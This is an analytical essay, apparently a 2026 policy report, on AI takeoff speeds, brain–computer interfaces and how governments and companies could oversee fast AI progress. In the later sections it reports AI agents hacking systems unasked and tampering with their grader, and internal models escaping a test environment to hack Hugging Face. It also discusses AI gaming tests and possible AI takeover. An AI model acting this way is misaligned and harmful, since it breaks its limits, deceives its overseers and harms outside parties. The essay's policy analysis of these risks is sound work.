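Hard takeoff, soft takeoff and slow spread predict different results for the measurements that companies have just started to publish. The table leaves out merger, which makes no firm prediction about them.

| Measurement | Slow spread | Soft takeoff | Hard takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability indices inside the leading companies | They rise at a steady rate | They steepen at several companies | They steepen sharply at one |
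| Research compute | Progress slows when compute does | Progress and compute rise together | Progress speeds up even with little extra compute |
| Gap between the best internal models | A few months | A few months | It widens from one model to the next |
| AI's usefulness outside AI companies | It grows slowly | It grows visibly faster | It may change little until late |

AECI now rises by about 29 points a year, compared with about 15 before October 2025. At a constant pace, it would gain 14 or 15 points in six months. Christiano's old schedule, in which research speed doubles again six months after the first doubling, would put the pace at nearly 60 points a year by the middle of 2027. Even with noisy data, the two paths should be easy to tell apart by the end of the year. A smaller acceleration would be harder to detect, especially as Anthropic's benchmarks are running out of difficult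 questions. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

More of the necessary data may become public. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to track how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents and how it allocates compute, and plans to let outside evaluators check the figures. The compute figures could settle much of the dispute between Cotra and Tadepalli if they separate experiments from training new models and start before October 2025. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, has released Anthropic's loss curve, so outsiders can start to see whether OpenAI's break was a local backlog or something more general. Comparable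 figures from DeepMind would help even more, because a speed-up at one company could come from its own history.

Companies could also measure how much people still contribute. At DeepMind, a human has a part in nearly nine out of ten code changes, but that figure includes both people who supply the crucial idea and people who only approve the change. A laboratory could give the same research problems to AI alone and to AI with a human partner, and compare the results as the models improve. If the human partner stopped making a difference, a faster connection to that person's brain probably wouldn't help.

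## Can people joined to machines keep pace with machines alone?

The merger narrative holds only if a link between brain and computer can carry much more information than speech and typing do, and if the person using it improves on what the machine could do alone. Brain–computer interfaces made rapid progress in 2026, but nearly all of that progress was in restoring abilities that patients had lost.

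### Brain implants in late 2026

The longest record of everyday use of a speech implant comes from a man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026) describe the implant in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*. Surgeons put 256 electrodes into the part of his cortex that controls speech. When he tries to talk, software estimates every 80 milliseconds which English sound he is attempting, and a language model picks the most likely words from a vocabulary of 125,000.

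His carers need about 20 minutes a day to connect the cables, and he then uses the system for up to 19 hours. Over 19 months he produced 183,060 sentences at home, at an average of 56 words a minute, and kept a full-time job. When he repeated sentences from a screen, the decoder got more than 99% of the words right. Everyday talk was harder to decode, and he rated 53% of his sentences as perfect at the first attempt and another 26% as mostly correct.

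Neuralink announced a faster result in October. One participant with ALS reached 75 words a minute in the first week, with about one word in 17 wrong, according to IT之家's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026). The company has not disclosed what kind of task the participant was doing. Its rival Paradromics reported in September that its first participant had talked to her grandchildren by phone, choosing her own words.

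The table compares these speeds with ordinary ones. The figures for phones and conversation come from *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*. The last column ignores errors and assumes five letters per word and one bit of information per letter, because English is so predictable that each letter conveys about as much information as a yes-or-no answer.

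| Way of communicating | Words a minute | Bits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Typing on a phone | 36 | 3 |
| Speech implant, everyday use at home | 56 | 5 |
| Neuralink's speech trial, first week | 75 | 6 |
| Expert typing on a keyboard | 120 | 10 |
| Conversation | 160 | 13 |

For someone who can't speak, 56 words a minute is life-changing. For someone who can, it would be a step down.

Cursor control comes closer to matching a healthy body. The usual test shows a grid of N targets, and the score in bits a second is

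log₂(N − 1) × (correct selections − wrong selections) / seconds

A person who hits one of 256 targets every second without mistakes scores about 8 bits per second. Card and colleagues' participant scored 2.9, with electrodes in a region that mainly controls speech. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), which relays Neuralink's own figures, reports that able-bodied people score 8 to 10 with a mouse and that one Neuralink participant has passed 10. That is the closest an implant has come so far to outperforming a hand, but the result comes from one person on one task, clicking on squares.

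A merger would also need a good connection from the computer to the brain. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Xing, Zhang and Tu, 2026) reviews a study of five people who received electrical stimulation in the brain's touch area for between two and ten years. The stimulation still produced sensations of touch in the person with ten years of use, but feeling a touch on a missing or numb hand is much less than receiving a thought. Neuralink also wants to restore sight by stimulating the visual cortex, starting with low-resolution images.

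### How many people have implants, and for how long

One review that Xing and colleagues cite counted 67 people in long-term trials between 1998 and 2023. Another, with broader criteria, counted 214. Neuralink has since added more than 30. In November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let it begin a pivotal trial, the kind a company needs before it can apply to sell a device. Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* notes that the implant is still experimental.

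Synchron had hoped to start its own pivotal trial in 2026. Its device sits inside a blood vessel, so surgeons don't have to open the skull. In November the company stopped enrolling people in a trial of its second-generation implant because of a problem with the lead that connects the electrodes to the electronics, according to 虎嗅网's *融资3.45亿美元后，最“微创”的脑机Synchron卡在引线上* (2026). Ten people had received the first generation, and the longest had used it for more than five years.

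China has gone furthest towards ordinary medical use, with a modest device. NEO, from Tsinghua University and the company Neuracle, has eight electrodes that rest on the membrane around the brain. It lets people with spinal cord injuries open and close a hand using a motorised glove, and China's regulator approved it for sale in March 2026. Merge Labs, Altman's company, aims to do something much more ambitious, which is to reach neurons with molecules and ultrasound instead of electrodes, but it had no results in people when it launched in January 2026.

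Nobody knows how long a brain implant can last. A Dutch woman with ALS used hers for seven and a half years, until her control became unreliable, although her doctors found no technical fault. Xing and colleagues describe damage to the coatings, insulation and tips among 980 electrodes that surgeons removed from three people after roughly two and a half to six years. A paralysed patient may reasonably accept another operation every few years, but a healthy office worker would want a large benefit in return.

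### Ten bits a second

Musk's argument for implants is that the brain is fast, but speech and typing are slow ways to get information out of it. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister think the brain itself is slow. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), they estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits a second, while the senses take in about a billion.

The figure comes from counting how many possibilities a person distinguishes in a given time. An expert typist hits about ten keys a second, and at one bit per letter that makes 10 bits a second. A Rubik's cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, so identifying one takes 65 bits. Before solving the cube blindfolded, a champion studies it for about five and a half seconds, which works out at 12 bits a second. Video games and memory contests give similar results.

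If this is right, almost all the capacity of a faster link between brain and computer would go unused. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second, and that he could use a telephone instead.

Zheng and Meister measured output, but a person may think far more than they can type, and an implant might pick up thoughts before they turn into words. They answer this objection with the game of Twenty Questions. One player silently thinks of something, and the other can often identify it with 20 yes-or-no questions, which can distinguish about a million things. The first player therefore picked one of roughly a million possibilities in a few seconds of thought, without moving, which again comes to 10 bits a second or less. But this counts only the final choice, and the player may have pictured a dozen animals in some detail before settling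 on one.

Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski object in *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (2025) that the estimate leaves out the fast, unconscious control of the body. Someone who walks over rough ground while talking constantly makes fine corrections that typing tests don't measure. Sauerbrei and Pruszynski are surely right about the brain as a whole, but a person's sense of balance would add little to a superhuman intelligence.

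Hardware is probably not the limit. Paradromics' *Think Fast* reports more than 200 bits a second through the company's device. Researchers played sounds to sheep and decoded them from the part of the brain that handles hearing. Electrodes can evidently carry much more than 10 bits a second of what an animal hears, but no one has shown that a person could deliberately send that much.

People would still be useful at a low rate, since one bit can matter enormously if it decides whether to launch a missile. But a low rate does limit how much they can supervise. Davidson's GPT-4 example had 300,000 tasks running at once. A person working an eight-hour day at 10 bits a second produces 288,000 bits, enough for about one yes-or-no answer per task.

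The answers also carry less information as machines learn to predict them. If yes and no seem equally likely to an AI, its partner's reply carries one bit. If the AI can predict the reply with 99% confidence, the reply carries only 0.08 bits on average. A merged person would give the machine an unusually good view of their brain, which would help it predict their answers and work without them.

### What people add to AI

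People already work in teams with AI, connected only by a screen. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments on such teams in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). The teams did better than people alone, but on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. Adding AI helped when the people were better than the AI, but adding people made the result worse when the AI was better. Teams did better on tasks that involved creating something than on those that involved choosing between options.

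Two of the experiments show what makes the difference. The last column gives the score a team would get if its two members made their mistakes independently and it always trusted whichever was right.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together | Perfect choice of whom to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 88% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% | 95% |

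In both cases the team could in principle have beaten its better member. The people who knew about birds could tell when to overrule the AI, while the people reading hotel reviews did barely better than chance and overruled it at the wrong times, which an implant wouldn't have fixed. The gain from choosing well between the person's answer and the AI's also shrinks as the AI improves. If the AI were correct 99% of the time, even a perfect choice between its answers and the hotel readers' would add only about half a percentage point.

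The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so the AI in them was much weaker than today's, but newer trials have had similar results. In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, doctors who used GPT-4 scored a median of 76% on difficult diagnoses, compared with 74% for doctors without it and 92% for GPT-4 alone. For *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 members of the public in Britain descriptions of medical problems. Language models alone named a relevant condition in 95% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than people without them.

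Even Bean's result offers some hope for the merger narrative. Many participants left out important symptoms or misunderstood the AI's reply, and a better link between person and machine might reduce these failures of communication. But that would help the AI learn what the patient knows without making the patient any better at diagnosis.

Chess has the longest history of teams that combine people and computers. Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997 and organised a match the next year in which both players could consult computers. In 2005 two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an open tournament against grandmasters who also had machines, because the amateurs were better at deciding which program to consult and when. The programs then improved, and by the late 2010s a human partner no longer gave a clear advantage. Correspondence players are still allowed to use engines, and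 nearly all games at the top level are draws, so whatever people add, if anything, rarely changes the result.

Human partners were therefore useful for perhaps 10 or 20 years after machines overtook the best player. AI research in 2026 still seems to be in the earlier phase, when people do some of the most important work better than AI. This supports Licklider's idea of a temporary partnership, but the merger narrative depends on a lasting one.

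### Copying a brain into software

Whole brain emulation would avoid relying on a slow biological brain. It has three stages: mapping how the neurons connect, working out what each connection does, and running a model that behaves like the original brain.

| Brain or piece of brain | What researchers have mapped | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | All 302 neurons | 1986 |
| Fruit fly larva | About 3,000 neurons | 2023 |
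| Adult fruit fly | About 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections | 2024 |
| Cubic millimetre of human cortex | About 57,000 cells and 150 million connections | 2024 |
| Cubic millimetre of mouse cortex | About 200,000 cells and 520 million connections | 2025 |

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, more than 600,000 times as many as the fly. The human sample took up 1,400 terabytes. A whole brain is over a million times as large, so at that rate its raw images would fill more than a billion one-terabyte drives.

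Simulations of brains have grown much faster than maps of their wiring. Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) simulated the whole adult fly brain with a simple model, which correctly predicted which neurons respond to sugar and help the fly extend its mouthparts to feed. In 2025 a team from Japan and the Allen Institute in Seattle simulated a mouse cortex of nearly ten million neurons on the supercomputer Fugaku, at about a thirtieth of real speed. But nobody has mapped a whole mouse cortex, so the team had to fill in the wiring from averages. The result is a model of a typical mouse, without any particular mouse's memories, so an emulation meant to preserve a person can't be built this way.

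Biologists have had the worm's wiring diagram for 40 years and still can't reproduce its full behaviour, because the diagram doesn't show how strong each connection is or how chemicals in the brain change it. AI is helping to map brains, and software now does most of the tracing of neurons through the images. Measuring how the connections behave requires recordings from living brains, which are harder to speed up.

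### Surgery at the speed of surgery

Neuralink took about eight years to reach its first patient and almost three more to get permission for a pivotal trial. In those three years, AI went from writing short programs to writing most of Google DeepMind's production code.

Approval would not bring rapid adoption either. Deep brain stimulation, which treats Parkinson's disease and other disorders with pulses from a brain implant, has had FDA approval since 1997. *Payers, Proof, and Public Trust* (Jha, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 1% to 2% of eligible Americans with Parkinson's or essential tremor have the operation each year, and that about 244,000 people worldwide have benefited from it. That total averages about 8,400 people a year. At the same rate, brain–computer interfaces would reach some 160,000 people, or roughly one in 50,000, by 2045, when Kurzweil expects the merger.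 One expert in The Debrief's *neuralink reaches 21 patients as elon musk continues push* expects hundreds of implants a year, rising to the low thousands and eventually perhaps tens of thousands.

Supporters of merging can reply that AI will speed up neurotechnology too, as it already has. When Card and colleagues replaced their participant's decoder with a transformer-based one, the new decoder made fewer mistakes using the same implanted electrodes. Better AI could also design safer materials, control surgical robots and interpret existing recordings of brain activity.

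AI can't easily shorten the wait to see how an electrode holds up after six years in living tissue. Laboratories can age materials artificially, and Paradromics has four years of stable recordings from two sheep, but a careful regulator will still want to follow people for some time. Three generations of implants with two years of follow-up each would take six years, even if an AI designed each one instantly. A non-surgical device of the kind Merge Labs wants would spread much faster, and is probably the merger narrative's best chance.

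The other reply is that governments could slow AI down until people catch up. They may hardly need to if the survey panel that expects AI to match top professionals around 2050 is right. But if the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, the delay would have to last at least a decade, judging by Neuralink's history. The delay would also just postpone the problem unless people turned out to have something to contribute when it ended.

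### Results that would change the odds

A laboratory that compares AI alone with AI and a human partner could add a third group, in which the partner has an implant. The first volunteers could be patients who already use their implants to work, so no healthy person would need surgery. The merger narrative would look much stronger if the third group outperformed the other two and kept its lead as the models improved. If the human contribution instead shrank to nothing in one field after another, as it did in chess, people might still hold a legal veto over machines, even though the machines no longer worked better with them.

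A volunteer who could deliberately send 40 or 50 bits a second, several times what is possible by voice or hands, would refute Zheng and Meister's prediction. This would show that a faster connection between brain and machine would have more information to carry, but not yet that the machine would benefit from it.

The result to watch for in emulation is a model, built from a scan of a mouse's brain, that can follow the route the mouse had learned through a maze. That would make the software version of the merger a serious engineering project. Emulating a person would still be a long way off, but copies of a person could run as fast as the hardware allowed, which no implant can offer.

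## Rules for an abrupt arrival

A hard takeoff would be over before a legislature could respond. The European Union took more than three years to turn its AI Act from a proposal into law, and a hard takeoff lasts months at most. Governments can move faster in a crisis. In September 2008 the US Treasury asked Congress for $700 billion to rescue the banks, and the president signed the law 13 days later. But the Treasury and the central bank already had staff who understood banks and could see which ones were failing. No regulator has a comparable view of the research inside AI companies, so even a law passed that quickly would have nobody ready to carry it out.

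Rules for a hard takeoff therefore have to be written before it starts and based on forecasts. David Collingridge described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* in 1980. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, industries depend on the technology and changing it is slow and expensive. Refiners began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s, for example, and the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars stopped in 2021. A hard takeoff makes Collingridge's dilemma worse because the harm may become clear only in the last few weeks, and the AI might then resist being changed.

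Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct later. The RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation, proposed a strategy in 2026 that also rests on keeping options open. For a hard takeoff, this would mean that governments should make sure they could stop AI research, without having to decide now whether to do so. They would need to know where the chips are, have the legal power to halt a training run and employ people who can judge the evidence. These preparations would cost much less than a pause, and little would be lost if no takeoff came. The weakness of this approach is that an option can expire before a government decides to use it.

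### Which problems cannot wait

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, offer a way to decide what to do first. They expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into a few years and to force people to make many decisions that are hard to reverse. It is tempting to leave those decisions until superintelligent advisers can help, assuming that the advisers are trustworthy. MacAskill and Moorhouse identify three kinds of problem for which this won't work:

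- the problem arrives before the advisers do;
- the chance to solve it disappears early;
- the problem affects when and how people will use the advisers at all.

An AI-designed plague could belong to the first kind. An agreement to share the wealth from AI may belong to the second, since countries will find it easier to agree while nobody knows who will be ahead. The third includes deciding who gets access to the best models. Decisions about pensions for people who live to 150 can probably wait.

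People would have to secure control of a hard takeoff before superintelligence exists. They may have only one chance, and failure would leave them with advisers they can't trust. The table lists the main instruments that governments and companies could prepare.

| Instrument | What someone has to detect | Who acts | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | The amount of computation in a training run | A regulator | Better algorithms reach the same ability with less |
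| Capability threshold | A dangerous ability | The developer or a testing body | The test misses the ability |
| Research-acceleration trigger | A jump in the pace of AI research | At present, the developer | The evidence arrives late |
| Duties on internal models | Powerful models in use before release | The developer, then a regulator | Nobody outside knows that the model exists |
| Outside auditors | False or unsupported claims about safety | The auditor, perhaps with a regulator | The auditor lacks access, time or power |
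| Agreed pause | A company that keeps going | Companies, with government backing | One company refuses |
| Verified treaty | Hidden chips and secret research | Governments | A small secret project turns out to be enough |

### Thresholds for compute and capability

A compute threshold might cover every model that takes more than 10²⁶ operations to train. This appeals to regulators because chips are physical objects that few companies can make, and developers can estimate the total before training begins. But on Ho and Whitfill's figures, the compute needed for a given ability falls by about two-thirds a year. An ability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take only about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. If better software alone drove an intelligence explosion, efficiency would rise much faster, and a fixed threshold would miss the explosion.

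Capability thresholds are closer to what matters. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for catastrophic risks, has one for AI that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. Testing for such capabilities is difficult, and Anthropic accepts that AI may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. The company has also stopped listing required safeguards for future models in advance because it found the lists too rigid. It now asks developers for a strong argument that the risk is under control. That is sensible when nobody knows what the right safeguards are, but it leaves the company to judge its own argument, which Anthropic thinks third parties should eventually do.

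### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

The pace of AI research is a more direct warning of a hard takeoff. Under Anthropic's policy, a model crosses the threshold for automated research if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The company can also meet the threshold through "dramatic acceleration", which has three conditions:

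1. Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the old rate. The old rate means both what it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it saw without such help, over at least three generations of models.
2. Automation of research is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the doubling.
3. If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

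In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithms each used to improve threefold a year, so effective compute grew ninefold. At twice that rate, it would grow 81-fold in a year.

In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that a steady pace of progress does not meet its threshold, even if progress would be far slower without AI. A company in Google DeepMind's position, with AI writing most of its code and its capabilities index rising in a straight line, would therefore not meet it. Anthropic reasons that whatever is offsetting AI's contribution may continue to do so. But a company could hand most of its research to AI without any warning, then accelerate suddenly if the obstacle disappeared.

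People disagreed for months about whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold. METR agreed with the company that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. On 6 November Cotra concluded from METR's measurements that the company had crossed it.

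Four days later Anthropic agreed, in a revised prospectus for investors. It based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, rather than on its current models. The day before, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is going.

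A trigger based on expected acceleration is the right design for a hard takeoff. On Christiano's old schedule, research speed would double repeatedly, without limit, within a year of the first doubling. A company that waited for a full year of doubled progress would confirm the acceleration too late to act on it. Anthropic has told investors that it noticed an earlier acceleration only after it had happened. However, outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen, and Zinner notes that the prospectus does not identify the future models or quantify the acceleration Anthropic expects from them.

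Crossing the threshold has also changed little so far. Anthropic says it is evaluating the implications. Its policy calls for ambitious security projects, logs of all critical AI development, thorough tests of its models' behaviour and public reports on the results. Anthropic promises to delay development only if it is clearly ahead and no competitor will soon have a comparable model, or if every competitor at that level has strong safety measures. It makes no such promise if competitors are close behind and careless, which is when a race is most likely. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too.

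In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to stop training if a model's abilities far outstripped safety research. One executive argued that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor. The argument has some force, because a company that stops alone loses its influence over the others. But the argument also means that Anthropic's trigger works mainly as a public warning that somebody else has to act on.

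### Models that never leave the company

A rule that applies only when a product goes on sale would miss a hard takeoff, because the most important models would be doing research inside the company. Anthropic's policy covers any internal model that carries out large-scale research fully autonomously. If the company concludes that such a model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. On Davidson and Houlden's median assumptions, software would double in efficiency about every 11 days once AI had fully automated the research, so it could become about six times as efficient before the analysis was due.

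A law against hard takeoff should require a company to give notice before it starts using such a model, and should give a regulator a short period to object. The regulator would still need a way to find models that a company failed to report. Employees are probably the best source. Anthropic promises to share its full risk reports with at least 200 employees and to protect those who report violations. A secret is harder to keep among 200 people than among ten, but a project that had automated most of its research would need to tell fewer people.

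### Auditors and the White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 the White House announced an accord with AI companies on voluntary safety commitments. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with the companies instead of regulating them. The accord relies on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force.

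The Accord had no dates until December, when SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to a schedule. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it aims to have convened an independent board committee to review compliance. None of these five steps requires a company to slow down, whatever its auditor finds, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that no date has been set for the auditors to finish.

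An outside evaluator is useful when it is willing to dispute a company's claims in public, as METR has done. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support the company's claim that the risk was very low. But METR's assessment in the autumn took eleven weeks, enough time for seven 11-day doublings, and outsiders still can't check most of its evidence. Anthropic's policy guarantees a full outside review only when a heavily redacted report covers a model that has crossed the threshold. The company has so far based its decision on future models, so it could argue that the guarantee does not yet apply.

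Lorica asks what meaningful independent evaluation would require. For a hard takeoff, an auditor would need continuous access to internal models and research data, because an annual audit would probably miss the whole event. The auditor should not depend on the company for its income, and should report its findings immediately to somebody with the power to halt the research. Under the Accord, companies will hire their own auditors. Financial auditors have much the same conflict of interest and are still worth having. Congress could also obtain evidence without passing a new law. The journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz supports the proposal.

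### Amodei's plan to slow down

In June 2026 Anthropic said the world would benefit from being able to slow down or briefly halt work on the most advanced AI, according to Semafor. It argued against pausing alone because, Quartz (2026) reports, it thought this would only change who was in the lead. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had previously written that even a substantial slowdown was untenable because authoritarian countries would carry on, but on 12 September he called on the whole industry to slow down.

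Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for his change of mind. AI had begun to speed up its own development across the industry, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to hack the program that graded their work. The damage was minor, but he worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because researchers could learn little from the weak models of the time about the dangers of later ones, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

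His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same continuous access as employees. The evaluators check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic has committed to this step on its own.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because it raises legal problems.
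3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones and find ways to verify it.

Amodei compares the evaluators in the first step to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank supervisor is backed by a regulator that can give the bank orders. The second step needs a way to measure the pace of progress. METR's estimates for Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, depending on the method, so a company accused of breaking a limit of twice the old rate could easily find a method showing that it hadn't. A limit on something easier to count, such as the compute spent on automated research, would track the danger less precisely but be easier to enforce.

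The companies' incentives also work against a slowdown. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the October prospectus as a promise to accept evaluators but not to slow down alone. In his reading, recursive self-improvement is Anthropic's core business plan, and the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Still, a slowdown has some support. The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Altman backed a voluntary one and that more than 1,000 AI workers had petitioned the US government.

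### From an industry pause to a treaty

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project go further, calling for AI companies to pause or substantially slow development before they build a superhuman AI researcher, which the group expects in 2027. Ideally, the whole industry would pause, and an international agreement would follow. They believe companies are not on course to give such a system the right goals, and that using a flawed one to build its successors would make the problem much harder to fix.

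They also answer the objection that a pause would give China the lead. If an American company trained the system soon, they think, China could probably steal the training method and perhaps the model itself. Racing ahead would then produce two dangerous projects and little lasting advantage. This is a good argument against relying on a lead, but it depends on security staying poor, and a government could reasonably try to improve security first.

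Inspectors enforcing a treaty would have to find secret projects. Large data centres are hard to hide because they need a lot of power and cooling, but inspectors might still miss some chips. If they miss 1% of a country's supply and algorithms become three times as efficient every year, the hidden chips can do as much after about four years as the whole supply could at the start. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, this takes only two years. A treaty that limited chips but not research on algorithms would therefore become ineffective over time. Restricting the research as well would slow the process, since a secret project would have only its own discoveries to use, but research is harder to monitor than chips, which inspectors can count.

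An imperfect treaty could still be worthwhile, and it wouldn't have to last for decades if Amodei is right that one or two extra years would make a large difference. The treaty should also include a plan for resuming research. If it ended abruptly, companies could apply several years of new chips and ideas all at once, which could start the hard takeoff that the treaty was meant to prevent.

### Incumbents, concentrated power and false alarms

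Critics suspect that strict rules would mainly protect the companies asking for them. When Amodei proposed in June that the government should be able to block dangerous AI, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations that Anthropic wanted to lock in its dominance. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that others accuse the company of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by calling them dangerous.

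They have a point about costs. An audit that costs $10 million would be about 0.1% of what Anthropic spends on computing in a quarter, but it could ruin a start-up. The usual remedy is to apply the rules only to the leading developers, which would also let followers catch up while the leaders waited for approval. A pause that binds everyone, by contrast, keeps the companies in their existing order. In most industries, competitors who agree to limit their output are running an illegal cartel, so a government should set the terms of any pause and give it an end date.

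Concentrated power is the more serious worry. Officials who can stop any company's research may be tempted to take it over, and in a hard takeoff they would gain control of the most powerful technology in the world. Stan reports that the director of national intelligence already chairs the US task force behind the Accord's deadlines. MacAskill and Moorhouse list a takeover by the people who control superintelligence, as well as a takeover by AI, among the dangers of an intelligence explosion. The law could reduce this risk by letting one agency halt research but not run the models, and by requiring a court or legislature to renew each halt. But if governments do nothing, a few company executives will have the same power with even fewer checks.

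The alarm could also be false. If an explosion followed only one in five readings that showed a doubling of progress, four out of five pauses would be unnecessary, and companies and voters would soon stop taking them seriously. The response should therefore depend on how strong the evidence is. A weak signal could trigger inspections, which would do little harm if the alarm were false. A stronger one could trigger a freeze on the amount of compute that AI uses for research, and only strong evidence from several sources would justify a full pause.

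This approach works for a takeoff of many months if each step happens automatically. A takeoff of days would be over before inspectors had understood the first signal. Only a rule requiring a company to get permission before it hands its research over to AI could prevent such a takeoff, and the regulator would have to decide without having seen any acceleration.

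## Rules for a gradual arrival

If AI arrives gradually, governments don't have to get the rules right the first time. They can pass a law, see what goes wrong and amend it, as they did with cars and medicines. This applies to both a soft takeoff and a slow spread. It makes Collingridge's dilemma milder, because some of the harm appears while AI is still fairly easy to change. The time available for each correction stays roughly the same in a slow spread but keeps shrinking in a soft takeoff.

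### A law that takes three years

Suppose a law takes three years to pass, and lawmakers write it for the AI they can see at the start. By the time it passes, AI will be eight times as capable if its capabilities double every year, and 64 times as capable if they double every six months. Capability has no agreed unit, but effective compute is a reasonable stand-in.

| Capabilities double every | Growth while a three-year law passes | Time until capabilities have grown eightfold |
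|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2.8 times | 6 years |
| 1 year | 8 times | 3 years |
| 6 months | 64 times | 18 months |
| 3 months | 4,096 times | 9 months |

In a soft takeoff, the world moves down this table while the legislature is still debating. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, as in Christiano's schedule, the law that takes three years would arrive after most of the change.

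Models might improve just as quickly in a slow spread, but many laws would still stay current. Employers are slow to change how they hire, so a rule about software that screens job applicants stays current longer than a rule about the models themselves, which goes out of date as fast as the models improve.

### Planning to correct the rules

Adaptive regulation means that lawmakers expect to be wrong and arrange in advance to find out. It has four main tools:

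- *Incident reporting*: companies tell a regulator when something goes wrong, so that it can act before the problem spreads.
- *Sector rules*: the bodies that already oversee medicine, aviation or banking set requirements for AI in their own fields, where they know what a failure looks like.
- *Liability*: a company pays for the harm its product causes, which gives it a reason to look for dangers that no lawmaker thought of.
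- *Scheduled review*: the law says when the government must reconsider it, or lapses unless the legislature renews it.

Liability works slowly because court cases can take years, and a small company couldn't pay for a billion-dollar disaster anyway. Reviews held on fixed dates have the problem shown in the table. It would be better to reopen the rules whenever a public index of AI capability rises by a set amount. Reviews would then become more frequent as progress sped up, and nobody would have to decide beforehand whether to expect slow progress or a takeoff.

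### California's SB 53 and the hack it didn't cover

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect at the start of 2026. It requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the problem behind the law as an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may entrench bad policies if they act early or leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. SB 53 is supposed to produce evidence for better laws later. It has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

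Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to McGuireWoods (2025), a law firm. From 2027 the state will publish anonymised summaries every year. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* explains that large developers must also summarise for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. This requirement begins to address the problem of models that are never released.

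California's AI safety law, SB 53, did badly in its first serious test. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the hack triggered no duty under the law and that OpenAI disclosed it anyway. The state said the hack fell below the reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

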